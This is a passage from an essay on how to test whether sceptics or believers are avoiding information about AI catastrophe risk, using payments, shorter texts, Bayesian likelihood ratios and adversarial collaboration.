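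The payment gets all three to read, since each was only about 2 short of doing so. A refusal reveals avoidance only when the payment is plainly worth more than the person's time. If Vera's dread were twice as strong, for instance, she would refuse anything under 18. A payment can also hide mild dread by outweighing it, as Thornton's small payments for collecting HIV results may have done.

These tests are harder to use on AI catastrophe. No private citizen can buy cheap protection against it, so the information may be worth little to any of the three. A researcher would have to offer something they could each do, such as joining a campaign with a fair chance of changing a law. That might give Omar his first reason to read, and his behavior would then look like Vera's. A second difficulty is that Ruth might read the reassuring report because she expects it to be more accurate. The researcher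 could allow for this by asking her beforehand how reliable she thinks each report is.

A person can also have several of these reasons at once. Someone may be busy and mildly afraid, and may have settled on a low estimate of the risk partly because she never had the time or courage to check it. She would then use that estimate to justify not looking, which would make her less likely to find evidence against it. It is best to start by offering her the short version, because that removes lack of time, the most innocent reason for refusing.

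### How much one refusal shows

A refusal is evidence of avoidance only to the extent that avoiders refuse more often than other people do. Dividing the avoiders' refusal rate by other people's gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying our starting odds by that ratio gives the new odds. Suppose we start with a 20 percent chance that a particular person is avoiding the subject. The rates below are invented, and each row includes the evidence from the rows above it.

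| What she does | Rate if avoiding | Rate if not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that she is avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines a long report | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Declines a two-page version | 90% | 30% | 3 | 53% |
| Declines it again for a generous payment | 50% | 10% | 5 | 85% |
| Reads two pages of good news without payment | 80% | 20% | 4 | 96% |

The first refusal is only weak evidence of avoidance, because most people decline long reports about most things. Accepting can be more informative than refusing. If she had read the two-page version, the ratio would have been 10 to 70, and the chance that she was avoiding the subject would have dropped from 27 to about 5 percent.

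Multiplying the ratios assumes that each response adds new evidence. But if, for example, she distrusts the researcher and would refuse anything frightening from him, the second and third refusals mostly repeat the first, and 96 percent is much too high. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. Someone who begins by assuming that nearly every sceptic is in denial will end up believing it of almost anyone, so it would help if accuser and accused agreed on that figure first.

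Even a very high figure would be about the person, not AI. Vera could be avoiding the report even if the threat is imaginary.

### The same tests for believers

A person who expects an AI catastrophe can avoid information too. She may have changed careers because of that belief, made most of her friends through it, and told her family that the world is in danger. A good argument that the risk is small would be welcome, but it would also be painful because of how much of her life rests on the belief. A convinced believer can also decline information for Ruth's reason. If she is 99.9 percent sure that the threat is real, she will buy protection without further information, and perfect information is worth only 0.03 to her.

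| Test | For a sceptic | For a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter text | Two pages on why the risk may be high | Two pages on why it may be low |
| Payment | A generous sum for reading it | The same sum |
| Remedy | Something she can do to reduce the danger | A way to change her mind without losing her job or friends |
| Agreeable news of equal length | A reassuring report | An alarming report |
| A crux named in advance | A demonstration of dangerous behaviour | Years of progress without one |
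| The same standard elsewhere | Does she dismiss every danger that has no precedent? | Does she trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects? |

The last test, from another commenter on the forecasting project, is whether the concerned group trust long arguments about everything or only about AI. If they trust them about everything, they may be wrong, but they are consistent. Trusting them only about AI looks like special pleading, as does a sceptic's demand for precedents for AI catastrophe if that sceptic worries about other things that have never happened.

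Reading about a threat is weaker evidence of an open mind than it seems. A believer may read every new warning because she can't bear suspense, or because each one confirms what she thinks. A researcher should therefore check whether she reads the other side, and then whether she can describe it in words its supporters would accept. Both groups in the forecasting project could describe the other's view this way, so they probably weren't avoiding the arguments, but they may still have weighed them one-sidedly. Detecting that would take an experiment like Thaler's.

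Letting opponents design the test together also helps. Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, reports two American studies, with a total of 6,181 participants, that tested rival claims about which political camps respond least to evidence. The researchers fixed their predictions in advance and found only very small links between ideology and response to evidence. Before recruiting anyone, researchers who disagree about AI could similarly agree on what each side should read, how much to pay participants and what would count as avoidance.

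A person's stated reason deserves an answer, though, before anyone accuses her of avoidance. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which a chatbot gave people who believed conspiracy theories evidence about their own claims. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower, even though people often assume that such believers want to believe and will reject any evidence. Someone sceptical of AI risk may likewise have heard many general warnings but no answer to her actual objection. Believers in the risk may also have met only ridicule, without ever hearing a serious case for a low estimate.
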